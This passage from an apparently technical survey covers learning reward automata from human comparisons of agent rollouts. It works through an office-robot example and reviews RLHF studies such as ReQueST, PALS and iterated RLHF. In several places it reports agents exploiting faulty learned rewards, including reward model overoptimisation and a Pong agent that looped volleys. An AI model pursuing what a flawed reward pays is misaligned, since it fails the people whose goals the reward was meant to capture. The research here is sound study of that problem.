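With a human teacher, each test takes up the teacher's time. In these experiments, a person would have had to judge every episode, and the number of episodes is the number of training steps divided by the episode length. JIRP used 150 episodes in the office and 1,000 in each of the other two environments. AFRAI-RL used between 425 and 5,000. At ten seconds per episode, judging them would take between 25 minutes and almost 14 hours. Ten seconds is optimistic for an episode with hundreds of steps, unless the person reads a list of its events with the idle steps removed.

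The person could judge only some of the episodes, but the learner would then miss any contradictions in the rest. Skipping sequences the person has already judged saves less work than it would with a fixed strategy, because an exploring agent keeps producing new ones.

A person also gives less information about each run. The environment gives a reward at every step, so a 200-step episode provides the correct reward for each of its 200 prefixes. A person who scores only the whole episode provides one number, and the hypothesis's errors can cancel out in that total. Suppose the robot starts again after each round, and the hypothesis ignores both plants and mail. In one round the robot tramples a plant and delivers coffee, which should earn 0. In the next it delivers coffee and mail, which should earn 2. The hypothesis predicts 1 for each round, so its total of 2 is correct even though both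 predictions are wrong. The person would have to score each round separately to expose the errors.

The agent also needs rewards to learn from. In JIRP, the real reward at every step corrects the Q-function in use, even while the hypothesis is wrong. A person cannot supply a number for each of 150,000 steps, so the agent has to train on the rewards that the hypothesis predicts. It will then pursue whatever the hypothesis wrongly rewards until the person sees a run and objects.

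A single careless verdict can also do lasting damage, because JIRP looks for a machine that fits every stored episode exactly. Corazza and colleagues' noise tolerance would help if a person's scores varied slightly from day to day, but not much if the person overlooked a trampled plant and gave a 1 instead of a 0. A limit wide enough to allow that mistake would also allow the hypothesis that leaves out plants.

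A human teacher can answer membership queries more easily than the environment can. Gaon and Brafman's agent had to produce a sequence to find out its value, and AFRAI-RL needs a second set of Q-functions for this, but a person can read "coffee, mail, desk" and say what it is worth without the robot moving. Equivalence queries are harder for a person, because counterexamples no longer turn up automatically through the environment's rewards and have to come from runs that somebody has looked at. The learner can therefore put its membership queries directly to the person and let the agent practise on the hypothesis in simulation, which takes no human time. The person then needs to see only the few runs that the learner selects.

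## Showing a human the behaviour of a policy trained on the hypothesis

To choose which runs to show the person, the learner can train an agent on the hypothesis and use the runs it produces. Someone who cannot check an automaton may still recognise bad behaviour. These runs also matter most in practice, because a robot with this reward would produce them routinely.

### The protocol

One round of the procedure has six steps:

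1. A program trains a policy in simulation on the rewards that the hypothesis pays.
2. The program runs the policy and records each rollout with its label sequence.
3. It pairs each rollout with a partner, which is another run in the same environment.
4. It feeds both label sequences to the hypothesis and records which run should be better, or that they should be equal.
5. The person compares the two runs without seeing this prediction.
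6. If the answer contradicts the prediction, the pair is a counterexample, and the learner revises its hypothesis and starts again. If a set number of rollouts produce no contradiction, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

The first step is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that any convergent algorithm run on the environment combined with the hypothesis will converge to the best policy for the hypothesis's rewards. In practice training may stop before then, but poor training cannot produce a false counterexample, because the prediction concerns the two runs that the person sees. If the program instead asked whether the robot was behaving well, the person might blame the hypothesis for a badly trained policy.

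When the human contradicts the hypothesis about a pair, REMAP gets a constraint of the kind it already uses, such as "cmpd is worth less than cd". As with random tests, one mistaken answer can make the learner discard a correct hypothesis.

The person can watch the runs on video instead of reading lists of events, and may notice an event that the labelling function misses, such as the spilled coffee mentioned earlier. If they prefer a clean delivery to a spilled one and both have the same label sequence, no change to the states or transitions can repair the hypothesis.

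### Choosing the partner

The choice of partner determines which errors a comparison can expose. The table shows four partners for a rollout of each faulty policy. The plant-blind policy collects coffee and mail but crosses a plant on the way to the desk, which gives cmpd. The mail-blind policy delivers only the coffee, which gives cd.

| Partner | Plant-blind rollout, cmpd | Mail-blind rollout, cd |
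|---|---|---|
| Reference trajectory cd, worth 1 | Predicted better, person says worse: exposed | Predicted equal, person says equal: hidden |
| Another rollout of the same policy | Predicted equal, person says equal: hidden | Predicted equal, person says equal: hidden |
| Rollout of an earlier policy that delivers nothing | Predicted better, person says equal: exposed | Predicted better, person says better: hidden |
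| Deviation that collects mail and avoids the plant, cmd | Predicted equal, person says worse: exposed | Predicted equal, person says worse: exposed |

The learner usually gains nothing when a person compares two rollouts of the same deterministic policy. If the office is also deterministic and the robot always starts from the same square, the two rollouts are identical. The hypothesis predicts a tie and the person reports one, even if the robot tramples a plant both times. If the robot's moves sometimes fail, the rollouts may differ by a few idle steps, but the person will usually still report a tie.

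A reference trajectory avoids this problem because its value stays fixed whatever the policy does. As in random testing, one comparison with cd gives the rollout's exact value. A reference can only help to evaluate the other run in the pair, since any hypothesis that fits the data already gives the reference its correct value. Using the best possible run, cmd, as the reference therefore doesn't help to expose policies that earn less. A learner that knows cmd is worth 2 has already rejected the mail-blind hypothesis, under which cmd is worth only 1.

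Comparing the new policy's rollout with an earlier policy's helps check the latest revision. The new policy should do at least as well as the old one under the new hypothesis, so if the person prefers the old behaviour, the revision has introduced or kept an error. An old rollout can also reveal an error by chance. L\*'s first hypothesis gives every run 0, so a policy trained on it has no incentive to follow any particular route, but it may happen to deliver coffee with mail. If the learner kept that run and the person never judged it, comparing it with a rollout from the policy that ignores mail would expose the omission. But policies trained on hypotheses with the same error will usually behave alike, so old rollouts become less useful as the hypotheses become more similar.

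The learner can also create a partner by making the policy deviate. For example, it can pick one of the office's 108 squares at random, send the robot there, and then let the policy continue. At least one detour in 108 passes the mail, so the error would appear after at most 108 detours on average. If the person has confirmed that idle steps never matter, the program can show them only the detours that add an event. In a nearly empty office, they would not have to watch most detours.

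The approach becomes less practical when the undervalued behaviour needs several detours in the right order. Finding two specific squares by random choice could take 108² = 11,664 attempts on average.

### An error that rollouts expose and one that they hide

If the shortest route crosses a plant, the first comparison refutes the plant-blind hypothesis. The hypothesis assigns cmpd a value of 2, so it predicts that cmpd is better than the reference cd. The person sees a ruined run and says it is worse than cd, so after one question the learner has a labelled counterexample, cmpd with the value 0.

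The mail-blind hypothesis can pass any number of comparisons with the reference. If the mail lies off the route, the policy fetches coffee and takes it to the desk, and the hypothesis correctly assigns this a reward of 1. After a thousand rollouts, the person will have confirmed a thousand correct predictions, while the robot earns half the reward it could. Random label sequences, which ignore the office layout, reveal the hypothesis's error after about 20 tests on average.

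The result depends on the layout of the office. If the mail lay on the shortest route, the robot would pick it up by accident, and the person would prefer its rollout to the reference, although the hypothesis predicts a tie. That preference would reveal the error in an office where it does no damage, because the robot already collects the mail. If the plants stood away from the route, the plant-blind error would stay hidden but do no damage.

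### Where the lost reward comes from

A short calculation explains this pattern. Let *T*(policy) be the average value that the target gives to a policy's runs, and *H*(policy) the average value that the hypothesis gives to the same runs. "Best" is the best policy according to the target, and "trained" is the best policy according to the hypothesis. The regret, which is the reward lost by using the wrong automaton, is *T*(best) − *T*(trained). Adding and subtracting the hypothesis's values for both policies gives

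*T*(best) − *T*(trained) = [*T*(best) − *H*(best)] + [*H*(best) − *H*(trained)] + [*H*(trained) − *T*(trained)].

The first bracket is how much the hypothesis undervalues the best policy. The second is never positive if training finds a policy with the highest value under the hypothesis, but it could be positive otherwise. The third is how much the hypothesis overvalues the trained policy.

Rollouts of the trained policy provide information only about the third bracket. The program can compute the reward that the hypothesis predicts for them, and the person's answers show their true reward. Measuring the first bracket would require runs of the best policy, which are not available.

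The next table applies the formula to the two hypotheses, assuming that each policy takes the shortest of any equally valued routes. The second bracket is zero in all four cases.

| Hypothesis and office | Undervaluation of the best policy | Overvaluation of the trained policy | Regret | Does the reference expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-blind, plant on the route | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
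| Plant-blind, plant elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Mail-blind, mail on the route | 1 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Mail-blind, mail elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The second bracket matters when the hypothesis undervalues the best policy so much that another policy looks better. Suppose that, under the hypothesis, picking up mail ruins the run. The hypothesis then values cmd at 0 instead of 2, so the first bracket is 2. The trained policy delivers only coffee, which the hypothesis correctly values at 1, so the second bracket is 0 − 1 = −1. The regret is therefore 1, although the hypothesis undervalues the best policy by 2.

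*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a step-by-step version of this decomposition for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. Its example is an agent that chooses the action with the highest average reward in its data. An action that appears only once can look best by luck. If ten actions are all worth 0, each appears once, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours actions with overestimated rewards. Similarly, a policy trained on a faulty automaton tends to produce behaviour that the automaton overvalues. This is bad for the agent but helpful for testing, because its rollouts tend to include this behaviour.

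Jin and colleagues remove the overvaluation by subtracting from every estimate a penalty that is larger where there is less data. With high probability, the remaining loss is at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. They also prove that no algorithm can eliminate this part of the loss in general, because the recorded runs may contain too little information about that path. Rollout comparisons have a similar limitation. They can correct the hypothesis wherever the agent receives less reward than the hypothesis predicts, but the agent may never go where it would receive more than predicted.

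The decomposition suggests making the hypothesis too generous. If it undervalues nothing, the first bracket cannot be positive, and the regret is at most the overvaluation that rollouts measure. The learner would have to assume that any untested sequence might be worth 2, whereas L\* assumes that an untested sequence behaves like the sequences it resembles. The robot would try the mail early, because nobody had yet said it was worthless. But it would also try everything else that nobody had ruled out, and the person would have to reject each disappointing run. Algorithms that explore on their own often add such a bonus for uncertainty, but they get their feedback from the environment instead of a person.

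The expert in Rens and colleagues' method gives another kind of evidence about the first bracket. If the rollouts have a value of 1 and the expert knows that 2 is achievable, the regret is at least 1, whatever the hypothesis predicts.

### What a long series of agreements guarantees

As with tests on the agent's own episodes, enough agreements on independent rollouts of a fixed policy give a PAC guarantee over that policy's runs. In a deterministic office, every rollout is the same, so a single comparison with a reference of known value is enough to check them all. The mail-blind hypothesis passes this comparison, so its error rate on the policy's runs is exactly zero, the best that any such guarantee could establish.

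The guarantee no longer holds if the policy changes. Suppose the program trains a new policy on the same hypothesis, and no label sequence is more than *K* times as likely under the new policy as under the old. If the old error rate was at most ε, the new one is at most *K*ε. With ε = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 at *K* = 20 and no longer restricts the error rate. The old policy might have trampled a plant on one run in a hundred, when a move failed, while the new policy's usual route goes over it. *K* is then at least 100.

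Changing the environment has the same effect, even if the policy stays fixed. If somebody moves a plant onto the route, a policy that ignores plants will fail on every run, even if it passed every earlier test. The person would have to judge new rollouts after every such change and after every retraining. To save time, a program could check for new label sequences and ask the person to judge only when one appears.

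### Comparing queries asked during training with queries asked at the start

People used comparisons of an agent's behaviour to train it before anyone applied the idea to reward automata. The best-known system, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), represents the reward with a neural network called the reward predictor. The agent trains on the predicted rewards while a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a program keeps refitting the predictor to the person's answers. The person can also call a pair a tie or say that they cannot tell.

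The agents acted partly at random and the clips usually began in different situations, so two clips from one policy normally differed. To choose pairs of clips, the program trained several predictors, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The first comparisons came from an untrained policy, which moved at random. They made up a quarter of the total on simulated robot tasks and 500 of 5,500 on Atari video games. The rest came during training, at a rate that halved after the first 2 million frames for the robots and the first 5 million for the games. Christiano and colleagues chose this schedule so that the predictor would be reasonably good from the start and could still adapt when the agent reached new situations.

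They then tested asking all the queries at the start. They used eight robot tasks with 700 answers each and seven Atari games (BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and SpaceInvaders) with about 5,500 answers each. A program that knew the true scores gave the answers. They averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games.

Asking the human only at the start of training worked poorly. As the agent learned, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover, so the predictor captured only part of the true reward. Maximising that part could lead to strange behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the two players then repeated the same volley endlessly.

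The Pong failure resembles the missing mail more than the trampled plant. The agent had correctly learned that losing a point is bad, but the predictor undervalued winning one. Queries during training probably helped because an agent that keeps the ball in play and acts partly at random will sometimes score, so a clip with a point can appear beside one without. The paper does not test this explanation. An agent would be much less likely to find mail in a distant corner of the office by accident, because going there is further from its usual behaviour.

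Humans answered no queries in the comparison of query timing, but they did in the main experiments. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per query, and each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. On the robot tasks, their answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. This suggests that people can judge an agent's current behaviour quickly and well enough to train it, at least when the relevant behaviour fits into a short clip.

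Many of the wishes that require a reward automaton involve behaviour that doesn't fit into a short clip. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Someone who follows these rules and sees a robot arrive at a desk cannot consider whether it trampled a plant a minute earlier. For a reward automaton, the person must see the whole run or a list of its events. Christiano and colleagues found that, beyond a certain clip length, the time needed to judge a clip grows roughly in proportion to its length. Short clips may have been too short even for their own tasks. With human answers, their agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because the clips were confusing.

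### Later evidence on using the current policy's behaviour

A comparison is "on-policy" if it concerns the current policy's behaviour and "off-policy" if it concerns behaviour from another source. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why elaborate ways of choosing informative pairs of clips often do little better than random choice. They found that the chosen clips often showed situations the current policy no longer visited. Restricting the queries to recent behaviour improved learning on simulated robot tasks. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history instead.

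That result is evidence against asking many questions about deviations, but only for tasks like theirs. A simulated robot that learns to walk can improve gradually, and each small improvement shows up in its recent behaviour. A robot that delivers coffee has no similar series of small improvements that would lead it to look for mail. Hu and colleagues also note that a reward learned this way can differ from the true one and still guide the agent well.

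Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, where a "run" is a written answer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a loop much like the protocol above. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and trained a policy on it. A separate, much larger reward model made the comparisons instead of human judges.

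The learned reward came closer to the judge's with each round. In the first round, training the policy too hard on the learned reward eventually drove the policy's true score below zero. By the fourth, the score stayed positive after similarly hard training. This is consistent with fresh rollouts exposing behaviour that the learned reward overvalues. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overvaluation remained after the fourth with every method.

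They found that keeping all earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the newest ones, and an automaton learner already does this by storing its counterexamples. They also found that restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable than continuing with the last one, because a policy that had exploited a faulty reward was hard to repair. Training a fresh policy for every hypothesis avoids that problem but requires more computation.

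On-policy comparisons are not always better, though. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three language models either on comparisons of their own answers or on comparisons from an existing collection. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answers without first learning a separate reward. The same preference model judged both sets. The figures are each model's win rate against a set of reference answers, corrected for length:

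| Model | Before training | After comparisons from the collection | After comparisons of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 improved three times as much with its own answers as with the collection. Zephyr improved less than half as much with its own answers as with the collection, and Phi-2 got worse. But after Zephyr had already trained on the collection, a second round on its own answers raised its score from 20.8% to 33.3%, while a second round on the collection raised it to 23.8%.

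Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse examples and later benefits more from good ones. This fits the regret decomposition. If a weak model's answers all lack some quality that the judge values, comparing them with one another cannot reveal it. For a reward automaton, this result suggests starting with varied runs, including some that no trained policy would produce, and switching to the policy's rollouts once the hypothesis is fairly good.

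*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) studies agents that start with a stored set of trajectory comparisons and can ask for more on newly generated pairs. Adding the stored comparisons consistently reduced the regret of the final policy, which supports combining stored and new comparisons outside language models.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of when on-policy comparisons help. It uses a quantity called coverage, *C*, which is larger when the sampling policy is a poorer representation of what the ideal policy would do. To get within a distance ε of the ideal policy, a learner that samples only from its initial policy may need about *C*/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about *C* ln(1/ε), because each batch improves the policy, which makes the next batch more informative.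 For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is 400*C* comparisons versus 3*C*. On-policy training also did better in the paper's experiments.

Both formulas contain *C*, and the faster rate requires each batch to exceed a threshold that depends on coverage. In Kim and colleagues' models, every answer has a nonzero probability, and *C* is at most the largest ratio between the ideal policy's probabilities and the sampling policy's. If the ideal robot always collects the mail and the current one does so once in 100 million runs, that ratio is at least 100 million. If a deterministic policy never collects it, the ratio is infinite and gives no bound. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect rapid progress once the robot sometimes collects the mail, but it doesn't show how to get the robot to collect it the first time.

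Kim and colleagues also describe a sampling method that does not depend on coverage. It uses known features of the possible answers to choose informative pairs before training, and it needs only two rounds. A designer who already knew that mail was a relevant feature could use a similar approach in the office.

### Whether anyone has tried the whole loop with people

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people judged rollouts of a policy trained on a reward automaton and their judgments were then used to correct the automaton. The closest studies cover different parts of this process.

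*RLAF* (2025) also uses an automaton and a policy, but the automaton is already known and takes the human's place. It ranks pairs of the agent's trajectories, and a program fits a reward model to the rankings. In one version, the automaton keeps ranking new trajectories as the policy improves. This shows that such rankings can train an agent, but the method does not test whether the automaton is correct.

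*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) learns an automaton that represents a user's preferences over sequences of events. It starts from a given set of comparisons, and its guarantee holds only if that set contains certain informative pairs. The paper leaves to future work both asking a person about selected pairs and using the learned preferences to plan an agent's behaviour. REMAP queries a teacher about selected pairs, but Hsiung and colleagues tested it only with a simulated teacher.

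Studies with human participants have used other kinds of reward. *CRED* (2026) had people compare trajectories for tabletop and navigation tasks, and deployed the learned rewards on physical robots. It measured how closely those rewards matched the ones the task instructions implied. Each reward was a weighted sum of trajectory features, which is much simpler to learn than an automaton of unknown size.

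Two robot studies from 2024 showed participants the behaviour that a learned reward favoured. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), participants gave feedback on random trajectories for 20 rounds, either by choosing between two or by describing how one should change. They also rated the trajectory that scored highest under the learned reward, and the study reports these ratings for every fifth round. Verbal feedback led to better-rated trajectories and took less effort than comparisons. A remark such as "bring the mail as well" could also reveal that the learned reward undervalues a behaviour, even if no rollout shows that behaviour, but an automaton learner would need a way to turn the remark into a sequence.

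The interface in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) comes closest to the protocol's choice of partners. Participants ranked sets of robot movements and could press a button at any time to see the movement that the current estimate rated highest. They could also keep one movement in a box marked "Favorite", refer to it throughout the session and replace it if they found a better one. The researchers added the box because pilot participants had asked for a way to revisit earlier movements.

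## ReQueST and PALS: searching for trajectories that would refute the hypothesis

A policy trained on a faulty hypothesis tends to produce runs that the hypothesis overvalues, but it may never produce one that the hypothesis undervalues. A program can instead search for runs worth asking the teacher about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) developed such a search in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, using neural networks to represent the reward. Other researchers have built searches around automata.

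### The four searches in ReQueST

The 2019 method is called ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works as follows:

1. A program records random behaviour in the environment and trains a model that predicts what happens after each action.
2. It uses this model to make up runs, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. It trains a group of neural networks on all the labels so far to predict the user's next ones. It then makes up new runs, and continues until the predictions stop changing or the user is satisfied.
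4. The agent plans its actions with the learned reward and the learned model of the environment.

To make up a run, the program maximises

*J*(run) + λ log *p*(run),

where *p*(run) is the run's probability under the learned model of the environment. A large λ keeps the runs realistic. *J* is one of four scores, and in each round the program makes up one run for each score. The office examples show what the same scores could reveal about an automaton:

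| The search looks for | Error it can reveal | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Overvaluing | A delivery across a plant, which the plant-blind hypothesis values at 2 |
| Low predicted reward | Undervaluing | A delivery with mail, if the hypothesis says that mail ruins the run |
| High uncertainty | Either, where the answers so far leave the reward open | A delivery with mail, if the person has never judged one |
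| Novelty | Either, in situations unlike those already judged | A trip to a corner that no earlier run visited |

The program measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, and novelty by the distance from the runs the user has already labelled.

### Experiments with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST using labels from programs with access to the true reward. They compared it with two methods that collected labels only for runs in the training environment. One generated these runs with a policy that maximised the current learned reward, and the other with random actions.

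In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap in the upper right corner of a map. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during the test. ReQueST learned to recognise the whole trap, and its agent never entered it. The other methods recognised none of it, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The task strongly favoured ReQueST, because its queries could place the agent anywhere on the map, including inside the trap. The other methods had to navigate there and rarely did. When the agents were tested from the training start instead, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. A task where the program learned to recognise the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and was then tested on 0 to 4 showed the same pattern. In both tasks, the search helped with situations that training did not cover. A plant that somebody later moves onto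 the robot's route is a similar case.

ReQueST had less of an advantage in a car-racing game, because training and testing started in the same way. It still outperformed the other methods, mainly because they rarely drove off the road and so learned little about unsafe driving.

The team removed one search at a time to find out which mattered. Removing the search for low predicted reward hurt performance most in the racing game, while removing the search for uncertainty hurt it in the other two tasks. The search for novelty helped with digits at first but later produced images much like those the user had already labelled. Each experiment had only three runs, so small differences between the searches are weak evidence.

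In the navigation task, the search for high predicted reward found a region that the networks overvalued. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the networks wrongly predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The search therefore proposed the far corner, and the user labelled it neutral.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that the user can stop once the runs with high and low predicted reward look right and the runs with uncertain predictions are hard for the user to judge too. This is an informal equivalence query, but their experiments with simulated users could not show how well people would answer it.

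### A test with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea with paid contractors. The agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. In another version, it had to avoid touching two red blocks.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and a program learned from their recordings to predict video of it. The next stage took ten hours of human time. A contractor watched 500 simulated clips of random actions and drew a curve for each showing how good every moment was. The program then searched for 200 more clips, half with high predicted reward and half with low, and a contractor scored those too.

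In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A conventional reinforcement learning agent ate all three but fell at least 900 times during training. ReQueST reduced the number of unsafe acts by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones during training were all contractors' mistakes.

This suggests that people can judge made-up runs well enough to train an agent. Performance levelled off after about 250 clips, but these included both random and searched clips, so the result doesn't show how much the search contributed.

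The clips were also much simpler than the runs a reward automaton has to score. Each lasted less than a second, and the network scored one image at a time. Since the contractors gave higher scores for being closer to an apple, the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by adding a hand-written bonus, which the agent received when its predicted reward was high and then dropped within 15 steps, as happens when an apple disappears. This rule requires a short memory, which a reward automaton would have provided.

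### Applying the searches to an automaton

ReQueST adjusts its runs gradually to raise their score, which works for neural networks but not for automata. But a program can run an automaton on millions of sequences without taking up any of the human's time. For example, it can draw random sequences as REMAP does and show the human only those with the highest value under the hypothesis, or only those with the lowest.

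For the small office task, we can calculate how often each kind of test would contradict a wrong hypothesis. The sequences have the same distribution as in the earlier calculation for random tests, and the person compares each one with the reference cd.

| Hypothesis | All random sequences | Highest predicted value only | Lowest predicted value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-blind | 12.9% | 62% | 0% |
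| Mail-blind | 4.9% | 42% | 0% |
| Mail ruins the run | 4.9% | 0% | 5.3% |

The mail-blind hypothesis undervalues deliveries with mail, but it still gives them a value of 1, the highest value it ever gives. Searching for high predicted reward, rather than low, would therefore expose the error after 2.4 comparisons on average, instead of 20 with ordinary random tests. Many of the random sequences include mail, unlike the trained policy's runs.

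If a learner wrongly hypothesizes that mail ruins the run, every sequence to which the hypothesis assigns its highest value is valued correctly, so searching for high values cannot find the error. Searching for low values can, but it does hardly better than random testing, since most random sequences are worth 0 anyway. A learner should therefore use several kinds of search, as ReQueST does.

The learner also has to decide how realistic the runs should be. In the racing game, ReQueST did best when its runs obeyed the learned model of the environment, partly because unrealistic ones were hard to interpret. In the navigation task, it needed runs that the agent could not have produced from its starting point. For the office robot, searching only attainable sequences avoids confusing questions but misses runs that become possible only when somebody rearranges the office.

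### PALS and the search for a better deviation

A learner can also start from the behaviour it currently recommends and look for a change that the teacher would prefer. In *PALS*, Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues do this with an extended version of L\* that learns to play games. PALS learns a policy instead of a reward automaton. It starts with a preference oracle, which compares ways of playing, and safety rules written in linear temporal logic.

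PALS checks its hypothesis in an "audit" based on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible moves and explores the promising ones further. If the audit finds a deviation that the oracle prefers to the current policy, PALS has a reason to revise its hypothesis. A safety layer also checks whether the hypothesis breaks any rules. If it does, the layer changes the oracle's preferences during learning.

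Fishell and colleagues demonstrate PALS on Taxi, a standard test game in which a driver picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. They also compare it with Q-learning and plain tree search on other games, and sketch a proof that the learned policy is optimal under assumptions about the game's structure.

An audit like this could find the missing mail. If the robot's current plan is cd, the search might try cmd, which a person would prefer. But the oracle in PALS is a program that can answer as many comparisons as the search needs, and the search would have to be much smaller with a human teacher.

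One option is to ask only about small changes to the current plan. Thirteen different sequences add one event to cd, and nine of them can add it before the delivery. Comparing those nine with cd would refute both the mail-blind and the plant-blind hypotheses, because the person would prefer cmd and mcd to cd, and cd to cpd and pcd. But 113 sequences add two events, so the number of questions grows quickly if an error appears only after a longer detour.

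### Asking where rival automata disagree

ReQueST's search for uncertainty can be done more exactly with automata. A solver finds several automata that fit all the answers so far, and the learner asks about a sequence on which they disagree. The tool PICK does much the same with regular expressions.

Suppose the person has not yet judged any delivery with mail, and two automata with four states fit all their answers. One is the mail-blind hypothesis. In the other, the robot puts down its coffee when it picks up mail, which returns the automaton to the state Empty. A program runs both automata together to find a difference. After c, both are in Coffee. After m, the mail-blind hypothesis is still in Coffee but its rival is in Empty. After d, they output 1 and 0, so the learner asks the person to compare cmd with the reference cd:

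| Automaton | Value of cd | Value of cmd | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-blind | 1 | 1 | Equally good |
| Mail makes the robot put down its coffee | 1 | 0 | cd is better |
| Target | 1 | 2 | cmd is better |

The person prefers cmd. This preference refutes both four-state automata and leaves the target. The learner did not need to know the target to find this question, because the rival, though also wrong, differed from the hypothesis on a run that the hypothesis undervalued.

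Shah and colleagues use this approach to learn automata that accept or reject runs. They assume that the teacher never prefers a run that the target rejects to one that it accepts. If one candidate accepts only the first of two runs and another accepts only the second, a preference for one run eliminates the candidate that rejects it. If the teacher says the runs are equally good, both candidates are wrong. The answer "incomparable" eliminates neither.

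At each step, their program takes two candidates and a few runs that separate them. It finds the membership query and the preference query that would each leave the fewest candidates in the worst case. It then chooses between the two based on their cost, which the user sets, and how useful each type has been so far.

With simulated teachers, the program could replace membership queries with comparisons, but it sometimes needed many comparisons for each membership query it saved. For a six-state target that accepted strings with no more than four zeros in a row, it used an average of 32 membership queries and 35 comparisons when both types of query carried the same penalty. When the penalty for a membership query was eight times as large, it used 24 membership queries and 219 comparisons, or about 21 extra comparisons for each membership query saved.

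The experiments also relied heavily on equivalence queries. For a 40-state target that checked the length of a string, the program used about 23 equivalence queries, 19 membership queries and 8 comparisons when membership queries and comparisons had equal costs. Nearly half of its queries were of the type that a human cannot answer. Shah and colleagues note that the counterexamples were very informative here.

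Their program can also detect some of the teacher's mistakes. If no automaton of the current size fits all the answers, the solver identifies a set of conflicting answers, and the program drops them. A learner with a human teacher could instead ask about them again. But many mistakes cause no lasting conflict, because a larger automaton can fit them. For example, if the person wrongly says that cnd is worse than cd, the learner may conclude that waiting spoils the coffee.

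### How much trajectory data is enough

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses rival automata when the learner isn't told which events matter. The learner is given only the positions an agent has visited and the probabilities an expert policy would assign to its next actions. It must infer from these both the labels and the states of the reward machine.

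The learner compares two histories that end in the same position. If the expert would act differently after them, its action depends on the past, so the two histories must lead to different states of the reward automaton. For example, a robot beside the coffee machine might go to the desk if it already has coffee, but otherwise step towards the machine. A solver then looks for labels and transitions that send the two histories in each such pair to different states.

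Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than

|*S*| × *u*²

add nothing, where |*S*| is the number of positions and *u* is an upper limit on the number of states in the machine. If a candidate fits all histories up to this length, it fits longer ones as well. The proof cuts out loops, like the earlier argument about the length of JIRP's episodes, and for the office with at most five states the limit is again 2,700 steps.

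There are too many histories of that length to check, so their learner looks for pairs of histories that half of the candidates map to the same state and half map to different states. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the learner eliminates the candidates that map them to the same state. If the expert acts the same way, the learner eliminates none, because different states can lead to the same action.

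In one experiment, a robot patrolled four rooms in order on a grid with 16 squares. The formula gives a limit of 256 steps for a machine with four states, but much shorter histories were enough. The learner started with all histories of up to six steps, which left 1,152 candidates. It then asked about up to 250 selected pairs at each greater length. By length 13, it had found the correct machine, apart from the names of states and labels, in 29 of 30 trials. When pairs were chosen at random, an average of 378 candidates remained.

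A human expert would find this tedious. Seven rounds of 250 pairs make 1,750 questions, which would take almost five hours at ten seconds each. But if the robot should avoid a particular square and the labelling function has no event for it, this learner, unlike one given fixed labels, could still discover from the expert's behaviour that the square matters.

### Why agreement among the candidates is not proof

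Once all the remaining candidates are equivalent, no further question can separate them, but they may all be wrong. Shah and colleagues prove that their program eventually identifies the target, but only if the target is in the set of automata it considers.

The second hypothesis in the earlier run of L\* shows how this can go wrong. It had five states and gave mcd the value 1 instead of 2. L\*'s table had five different rows, so any automaton that fits it needs at least five states. If it has exactly five, each row belongs to one state, and every one-event extension in the table matches exactly one row, which determines all the transitions. So the second hypothesis is the only automaton with up to five states that fits the answers. A learner that considered only automata of this size would find no disagreement and accept a wrong hypothesis.

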